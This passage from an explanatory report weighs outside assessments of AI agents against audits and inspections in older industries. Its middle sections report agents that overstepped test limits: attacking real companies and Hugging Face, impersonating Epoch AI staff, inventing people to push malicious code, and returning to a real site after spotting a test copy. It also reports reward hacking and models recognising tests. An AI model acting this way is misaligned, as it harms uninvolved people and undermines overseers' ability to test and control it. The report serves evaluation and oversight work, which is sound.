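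This last finding bears on the claim, reported with the tracker's results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), that low-stakes cheating is a sign of worse trouble when more is at stake. A high score is a fair reason for a buyer to worry, but a low score is weaker evidence that a model will behave well, since a model that is honest on easy tasks may start to cheat when the honest solution becomes difficult.

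### Who pays for the tracker

Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan has an independence policy, lists changes to the results and invites readers to report errors. Participants in its public contests don't know which company's model they are attacking.

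The company still has many ties to the developers it ranks. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release, and that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest in October. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper by Dziemian's group. Gray Swan has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. When a company funds its own public tests with money it earns from developers, the developers are paying for those tests indirectly, even if none of them can change a score.

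The results don't simply favour these partners. Google DeepMind has both the best prompt-injection score and the worst reward-hacking score, and Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection. But developers that buy private tests may learn which attacks Gray Swan favours and train against them, which would improve their scores more than their safety. A buyer who relies heavily on the tracker could ask Gray Swan what share of its income comes from each ranked company and whether its paid and public tests use any of the same attacks.

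### When a test reaches real systems

Several tests in 2026 harmed or threatened uninvolved people. In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test run by Irregular, a security company. Gemini took the sites to be part of the test and then stopped, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular, which says it notified all the affected labs in late July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says one such test went wrong because its engineers had invented a company name for the target that matched a real internet domain, and the test environment was connected to the internet.

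The attack on Hugging Face in July also began as a test. According to Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The first message was a request for help with an impossible task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

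In July, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some safeguards. It found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained line of activity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer refused. The activity began on July 25, and the institute noticed it on July 28, when its security team saw unusual data leaving the test systems. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

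In October, a test by the assessor Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, affected Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs wanted to see how agents would behave when they could not succeed, so it told about 40 of them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI has not confirmed.

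On October 20 the agents began to probe Epoch AI's real website. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for them to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to its site and 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Trajectory Labs discovered this by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the site. Three days later some agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one, which shows that a model can recognise a test environment. Epoch AI then agreed to further tests with internet access, and its site received over 65,000 more requests.

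The agents accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on November 2, GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports. It admitted that it had started without Epoch AI's consent and had relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards. According to ITHome's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, Trajectory Labs now recommends fully isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking, and says the industry has no common safety standard for such work. Trajectory Labs is drafting one.

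### The containment duties in the contract

A refund test can also cause harm, because the agent sends email. If the laboratory loads real customer records and forgets to disconnect the mail server, the agent could tell thousands of shoppers that their refunds are on the way. The retailer should therefore add containment duties to the engagement letter. The right-hand column gives the reason for each.

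| Duty of the laboratory | Reason |
|---|---|
| Block the open internet at the network, and supply copies of any web pages the agent needs | Instructions to stay inside did not hold in several tests |
| Use only reserved test addresses, and check that every invented name is unused | Irregular's invented company name matched a real domain |
| Get written consent from the owner of any real system within reach | Trajectory Labs started without Epoch AI's |
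| Confirm that tasks are solvable, and supervise deliberately impossible ones more closely | Impossible tasks preceded the attack on Hugging Face and the probing of Epoch AI |
| Keep agents from communicating with each other unless the test requires it | Agents coordinated through a shared message board |
| Watch the test live, with a person who can cut the agent off | The UK institute needed three days to notice |
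| Tell the retailer, the vendor and anyone affected within 24 hours, and keep the logs | The labs heard about Irregular's problem in late July, after an incident in May |

The mechanism for cutting off the agent has to be outside the model. Anthropic later found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model it was dealing with real developers, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Gray Swan has outsiders try to break out of its test environments, monitors what agents do inside them, and bars contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

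Isolation may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. This is a dilemma for frontier developers, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure among the subjects that need research. The refund agent is an easier case because it needs only an inbox, a set of records and a payment tool, all of which the laboratory can imitate convincingly. The letter's liability term should still cover harm to strangers during the test, and the laboratory should carry that risk because it controls the environment.

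## Whether outside assessments have changed AI systems and reduced harm

Once the laboratory has finished its test and the vendor says it has acted on the report, the retailer could see three kinds of improvement. A better score means fewer attacks succeed when the laboratory repeats its test. A repaired fault means the weakness is gone, so untested attacks that relied on it fail too. Fewer harms in use means thieves take less money and customers' records leak less often.

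Better scores, repairs and reduced harm can each happen without the others. The vendor could train the agent to recognise the laboratory's 20 attack ideas but leave it vulnerable to a twenty-first, or repair a fault that no thief would have found. Most of the evidence on AI concerns scores, some concerns repairs, and very little concerns harm.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The clearest case of an outside test changing AI products is the Gender Shades audit. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies a face in a photograph as male or female. They used pictures of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin, while the shares in comparable collections were as low as 22.5% and 5.4%. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

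The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 without company names in it, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software within 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii did so within about 190. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

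| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The comparison is flawed because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and because the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name. Still, the audit very probably caused much of the change. The named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points in about a year, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The companies also couldn't have trained on the test pictures, because the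 researchers had kept them private, although a company could have collected similar ones.

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, which removed many of the hard cases. A vendor's retest after a repair can mislead in the same way even if its numbers are accurate.

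*Saving Face* (2020) tested whether the improvement extended to new photographs and other tasks. On a new set of faces, the gap in guessing sex was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had updated its product after the follow-up named it. Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.10 points. The improvement held on new photographs, so it looks like a real repair. But companies that had improved at guessing sex still had large gaps on other face-analysis tasks, and *Saving Face* suggests that a public audit may push companies to fix only the task it measures. A refund vendor might likewise harden its refund tool after a test without fixing the tool that changes delivery addresses.

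Nobody has counted how many people the repairs saved from mistreatment, but civil rights groups and members of Congress did cite the audit in letters about police use of face recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police. This looks like a case of an assessment leading someone to stop a release, but the audit was at most one cause among several, because the companies acted in the weeks after nationwide protests over racial equality. The repairs also created a problem, because IBM tried to improve its software with a collection of faces from Flickr photographs, and the people in them had not agreed to that use.

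### New York City made audits compulsory and learned little

A few researchers produced Gender Shades without being hired by any company. New York City tried to make similar outside audits routine. Since July 2023, employers there that use software to score or screen job applicants have had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied. The law can therefore reduce discrimination only if applicants avoid employers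 with low ratios, or if employers replace a tool because they expect to have to publish its results.

Audits can't change AI systems or reduce harm if they aren't there to read. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the audit reports and applicant notices of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit, and each decides for itself whether it needs one. The study's title refers to this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complies but never that one doesn't.

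An employer also has a financial reason not to publish its audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation per day. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.5 would help the plaintiff. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

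The audits that do exist are often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them, contained in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but they published their data so that others can check it. Among their findings:

- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.
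- An employer may rely on results pooled from other employers' use of the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell whether any of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.
- Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year.
- Reports rarely made clear whether the tool had changed between years, so a better ratio in 2024 might reflect a repair, a new version or different applicants.

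Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, whereas *Null Compliance* reported that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 and the ratios are independent, the chance that an audit with 20 ratios has at least one below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for women would be 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever auditors had disclosed the number of applicants with missing data,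 and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. Under a milder one, in which the applicants with missing data have the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

### The state rechecks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. Its staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. As in the Gujarat pollution experiment, a second check by someone with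 no stake in the first produced very different results, though the comptroller's findings are only potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. They say the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the problems the comptroller flagged. The department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Limited resources are a fair excuse, but the lack of evidence is not, since most complaints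 about hiring tools would probably have failed to reach it.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, even without enforcement. There is no evidence that the abandoned tools were the biased ones, so this can't be counted as buyers avoiding worse systems. The employers presumably went back to human screeners, who may discriminate more or less than the software did, and no law requires anyone to publish the screeners' impact ratios.

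### Meta's housing advertisements

The strongest outside check of an AI system in everyday use came from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements. A landlord could aim an advertisement at everyone in a city, and Meta's system might still show it mostly to white users. Meta settled at once and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. It also dropped a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing audience, and agreed to build a system to make the people who saw an advertisement more closely resemble those eligible to see it.

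In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets for variance, the difference in make-up between the users eligible to see an advertisement and those who actually see it. If women are 50% of the eligible users and 58% of those who see the advertisement, the variance for sex is 8%. Each target sets the share of advertisements whose variance must stay within 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department consented to, checks the results.

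Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. For advertisements that users saw more than 1,000 times, it reports:

| Measure | Target share of advertisements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

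Meta also met four similar targets that included smaller advertisements, and beat all eight by between 3.4 and 8 percentage points.

Guidehouse's own calculation matched Meta's figures exactly, but it started from totals that Meta had supplied. It could therefore catch arithmetic errors but not errors in how Meta had counted. Guidehouse had no access to the detailed records, so it created artificial data to examine Meta's method. Meta does not record users' race and estimates it from surnames and neighbourhoods, using an estimate if its probability is at least 50%. The results depended on that cut-off, which Guidehouse accepted as the usual choice in research and regulation.

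Guidehouse examined gaps in the live data more closely. Some of Meta's samples of users were too small, and its calculations left out some ad views, such as those where it didn't know the user's sex. Guidehouse calculated the most these problems could have made Meta's results look better, and found that Meta would still have passed. An assessor of the refund agent could treat missing logs the same way, by assuming that every refund missing from the logs was wrong and checking whether the agent still met its limit.

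This case comes closer to measuring harm than Gender Shades does, because the figures describe real advertisements shown to people, and the harm the government alleged was that some people were not shown housing advertisements. But Guidehouse compares the results with targets, not with the old system, so its figures don't show how much the settlement helped. Nobody compared the results with another advertising platform or measured whether more families found homes.

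Government investigators discovered the problem, and the reviewer's job was to make sure that the repair worked and kept working. When assessments reduce harm by finding faults that are then repaired, the weak point is keeping the repairs in place. In this case, the Justice Department could hold Meta to its targets under a court's supervision, which was due to last until June 27, 2026, and Meta had to send regular reports.

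### Repairs to current AI models

Developers of general-purpose models have also fixed flaws that outsiders found, though they publish much less about it. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An intruder who combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model could take over the session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI also said that the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen reports that year on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them led to engineering fixes or further training of its filters.

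The institutes also got past Anthropic's filters by disguising harmful requests in code that the filters failed to recognise. Anthropic said it responded by redesigning part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that disguise. If so, this is better evidence that the fault was repaired, because the redesign should also stop disguises the institutes didn't try.

Outsiders can't check these repairs well, because the developer reports whether they worked. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent case gives the attack's success rate before the repair but not after it. For models from 2025 and 2026, it is hard to find public records that include the weakness, the repair and a numerical retest by the outsider who found the weakness. A retest would matter most for faults in a model's behaviour, because a model trained to refuse one version of an attack may accept another, whereas an ordinary software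 flaw usually stays fixed once someone has corrected the code.

Publicly naming companies has worked less well with frontier developers than with the makers of face-analysis software. The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of its AI Safety Index. Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+, four companies' grades fell, including xAI's from a D to an F, and three stayed the same. A lower grade doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct, because the summer edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Even so, there is no sign of the quick, general improvement that followed Gender Shades.

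The difference may come from what each exercise measured. Gender Shades gave engineers one number, which they could improve by collecting more varied photographs, and a product that misjudges fewer faces is easier to sell. A safety grade combines many indicators, and to raise some of them the company would have to spend money or accept limits on what it does. Restoring a promise to pause development, for example, won't make a model more attractive to customers.

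### Nobody has compared incident rates

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare incident rates between AI systems or companies that had an audit or certificate and those that didn't. The claim that assessments reduce AI incidents therefore rests on the cases above and on reasoning about how assessments ought to work. Brundage and colleagues, for example, predict that auditing would improve safety if it were well executed and widespread.

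To test the prediction, a researcher would need to know which companies had been assessed, and in New York not even the regulator keeps a public list. The researcher would also need incident counts that mean the same thing at every company, but the refund vendor's questionnaire did not match its own logs on whether any incidents had occurred.

The effect would also be hard to see in a small sample. Suppose 5% of retailers without an assessment have an incident each year, and an assessment halves that rate. A researcher would need roughly 900 retailers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year.

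Finally, companies that buy assessments would differ in other ways from those that don't, which is called a selection effect. Careful companies may be more likely to buy an assessment, which would make assessments look more effective than they are. Companies that have already had a serious failure may also be more likely to buy one, which would make assessments look less effective than they are. An assessed company may also record more incidents because someone is looking for them. A fair count would have to include the incidents that tests themselves caused in 2026.

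Some of the missing evidence may come from new laws. Singer and colleagues describe California's 2025 law on frontier models as a response to the dilemma that acting early risks locking in bad policies, while waiting risks serious harm. The law requires disclosures that are meant to inform later policies. These should provide evidence about dangerous capabilities and major accidents at a handful of companies, but they won't reveal much about refund agents.

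### Whether audits give cover to unsafe companies

Sceptics argue that an audit can do harm by making a company look safer than it is, so that customers and regulators relax. They call this audit washing, and there are examples from New York. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit based entirely on test data whose dashboard marked every result green, for "clear". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Some early news coverage also encouraged false confidence by describing the law as a requirement to prove that hiring software was free of bias.

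These examples show that companies make misleading claims about audits. The sceptics also need to show that somebody took less care as a result, because a bad audit that nobody believes wastes money but does little further damage. An employer might have skipped its own check of the software after seeing the green dashboard, or a rejected applicant might have decided not to complain. Both are plausible, but neither Gerchick's group nor the comptroller measured them.

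Defenders of auditing reply that the fault lies with weak audits. Brundage and colleagues warn against audits becoming box-ticking exercises, and propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Gerchick and colleagues also want to improve audits rather than abolish them. They recommend, among other things, that companies file every audit with the regulator, that the regulator publish them all in one place, that old audits stay available when new ones appear, and that each report identify the version of the tool it covers.

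The cases give this reply some support. Where products measurably improved or a repair was shown to hold, someone outside the company had chosen or agreed to the measure in advance and applied it more than once. In the Meta case, a court could also enforce the result. New York's law requires no particular result, and the city barely checked the audits it received. But the cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to say with confidence which feature produced these results.

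The reply also has two weaknesses. First, it can't be tested unless its supporters say beforehand what a strong audit contains, because otherwise they can call any audit that fails a weak one. Second, audits are often weak because somebody wants them to be. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) examined the public comments on New York's rules and interviewed people who work under those rules. They found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of the tools the law covers, and auditors described trouble getting the data they needed. Companies will press for the same concessions in any law that makes them buy an audit.

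Better audits could still give false comfort. Guidehouse verified that Meta had complied with its agreement, but 14.5% of the larger housing advertisements still had a racial variance above 10%, as the agreement allowed. A reader told only that Meta had complied could easily think that its housing advertisements no longer favour any race.

A buyer has to check the threshold behind an assessor's verdict, not just the verdict. The buyer can also ask what result would have counted as a failure and when the assessor last reported one.

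## What audits and inspections achieved in older industries

Researchers have compared assessed and unassessed companies in several industries older than AI. This was possible because someone outside the assessed company usually kept a record of the harm, such as injury claims or hospital deaths. Some studies found a clear fall in harm and others found none. How much to trust each result depends mostly on how the researchers chose the comparison group.

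### Random safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency could have picked but didn't. Each workplace was paired with one in the same industry and region that was as close as possible in number of employees.

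Firms randomly chosen for government safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs than uninspected firms, according to Levine's 2012 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, and 4.4% of the inspected firms closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

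Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit workplaces where something has already gone wrong. Injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, which makes inspections look more effective than they are. But workplaces that attract complaints often have lasting problems, which makes inspections look less effective.

Voluntary schemes can also appear to work when they do nothing, if they admit only firms with good safety records. Levine imagines a hundred firms with average injury rates that adopt a useless safety programme. Two years later, some have fallen below the average by luck. If only those firms may join the scheme, every member has a better record than before. The US government's own voluntary scheme admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates, so its members' good records are weak evidence that it works.

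Inspectors often find gaps in a company's injury log and demand a fuller one, so the log can show more injuries after a visit even if the visit made the workplace safer. Levine's group therefore counted insurance claims for injured workers, which an inspection doesn't affect in this way. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to count wrong refunds from the retailer's bank records instead of the vendor's incident log.

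Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000:

1. The average firm's injury claims cost $25,253 a year, and 26% of that is $6,566.
2. Over five years this comes to about $32,800.
3. Executives in an insurer's survey put the indirect costs, such as lost production, at $2 to $5 for every dollar of direct cost. Adding these multiplies the saving by three to six.

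The third step is based on executives' impressions. Using the 9.4% fall in injuries instead of the 26% fall in costs would lower the range to about $36,000–$71,000.

The effect is real but modest. If a $60,000 outside assessment cut the retailer's average yearly loss by 9.4%, it would save $9,400 a year. Five years of savings would total only $47,000, and the benefit is unlikely to last that long for an agent whose model changes every few months.

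The comparison probably misses part of the benefit, though, because firms that weren't inspected knew they might be next, and some may have become safer as a result. Levine's study also covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state's most dangerous industries.

### Certificates for safety management

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for how a company manages workplace safety. It required certain procedures but no particular injury rate, so it closely resembles ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Its record is therefore some of the best evidence on whether certified procedures lead to better results.

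*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government injury data for 1995 to 2016. The study found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. It matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if injuries fall from ten a year to seven at a certified factory and from ten to nine at a similar uncertified one, the estimated effect of certification is two fewer injuries a year.

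There was also a selection effect, because workplaces that sought the certificate were already safer than comparable ones. This matters to a regulator deciding whether to make the certificate compulsory, because companies forced to get it may not resemble those that volunteered. A buyer who only wants a safer supplier can ignore the selection effect, because the certificate was a sign of safety either way.

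In Spain, by contrast, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found that companies in more dangerous industries were more likely to hold the certificate, based on a survey of 5,147 firms.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

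The only statistically significant difference was that certified firms had more fatal accidents. This doesn't show that certification causes deaths, because a building firm has more fatal accidents than an estate agency whether or not it is certified. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that certification is only loosely related to safety. Their comparison is weaker than the American one because they did not follow the same firms before and after certification.

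Results varied between companies under a similar scheme, Canada's Certificate of Recognition. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system*, matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others from 2009 to 2020. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell 28% more in the certified firms, with a plausible range of 16% to 37%. The rate of other injuries changed by the same amount in both groups. The benefit was greatest in large firms and recently certified ones, and certification had no effect outside construction. Macpherson and McLeod caution that even in construction, unmeasured differences between the firms may explain part of the result.

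The benefit was smaller in western Canada, where certified firms in British Columbia and Alberta cut such injuries by 12% to 14% more than other firms did, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). Injury rates also differed between certified firms with high and low audit scores. The certificate doesn't show the score, so the retailer should ask for the score or the full report.

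### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals can show that they meet the government's standards through a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, or a state review. A 2018 study in *The BMJ* compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had state reviews, using the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
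| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Patients' rating, in stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths was too small to meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. They concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality and was only slightly associated with fewer readmissions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

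The study shows that paying a private accreditor brings little measurable benefit over a state review, which suggests that a more prestigious assessor may not produce better outcomes. It doesn't show that inspecting hospitals is useless, because both groups were inspected.

Pellegrini (2019) argues in a surgeons' bulletin column, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cites a count of 170 published articles, of which 79% favoured accreditation or certification and 2% were negative. The count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and journals may be more likely to publish studies that find a benefit. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, identified 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit and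 five found none.

None of those 24 studies found overall harm, but an evaluation in Mexico raises the possibility. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and a possible rise in hospital deaths. Accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but the researchers thought this could not easily explain the rise they also found in deaths from heart attacks.

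### What happens while the inspectors are in the building

The Joint Commission also visits hospitals without warning. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted to the same hospitals up to three weeks before or after, using data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Because hospitals couldn't choose the week and patients don't time emergencies such as heart attacks around inspections, the two groups should have been very similar.

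Among patients admitted during an inspection visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in ordinary weeks, according to AcademyHealth, an organisation for health researchers. This is roughly one death fewer for every 560 admissions. The researchers reshuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times to test whether the difference was chance, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. Barnett and colleagues found a larger fall in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

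Death rates went back to their earlier level once the inspectors left. The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while someone was watching. If so, they already knew how to provide safer care but did not keep doing so after the visits.

An AI model that recognises a test may likewise behave well only while it is being tested. The California inspections had a lasting effect, possibly because they led firms to fix physical hazards, and those fixes remained after the inspector left. A cap on refunds in the payment system would similarly remain in place after an audit.

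### Restaurant grades and a missing outbreak

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display to customers. The economists Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, diners responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The result became a standard example of how simple public information can protect people. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. Officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that later researchers identified.

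*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis and reproduced the 20%, but extending the hospital data from five years to 26 pointed to a different explanation. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years before the grades and peaked in 1994. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Infections were already falling when Los Angeles introduced grades, and Northern California, which made up much of the comparison group, had escaped the outbreak.

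Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades too. In a later version of this test, the estimated effect of grades was a cut of about a quarter in food poisoning admissions in Los Angeles and a similar cut in the neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading. The researchers also found that the original model omitted a necessary term. Once they corrected both problems, the effect disappeared.

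Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, defend their finding that hygiene grading in Los Angeles reduced foodborne illness. They found a pronounced fall in illness compared with central and Northern California but no significant fall compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules may also have improved hygiene nearby. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, think this very unlikely. The full benefit would have had to reach ten counties spread over 55,000 square miles within three months, before inspectors could have visited most of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles.

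The critics have the better argument. The evidence does not show that restaurant grades reduced illness, and an improved grade does not establish that fewer people fall ill. Grades may still be useful in other ways, since the critics did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners' choices.

Researchers could easily repeat this mistake with AI. If a state began requiring audits of customer-service agents just after developers had fixed a widespread weakness in their models, incidents would fall in that state. A researcher with only a few years of data could then credit the audits.

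### Do security controls prevent attacks?

Computer security is the closest of these fields to AI, since both face attackers who adapt. In a survey of Israeli firms by the national statistics office, those with more security controls had suffered more incidents. This pattern is misleading because firms often buy protection after an attack.

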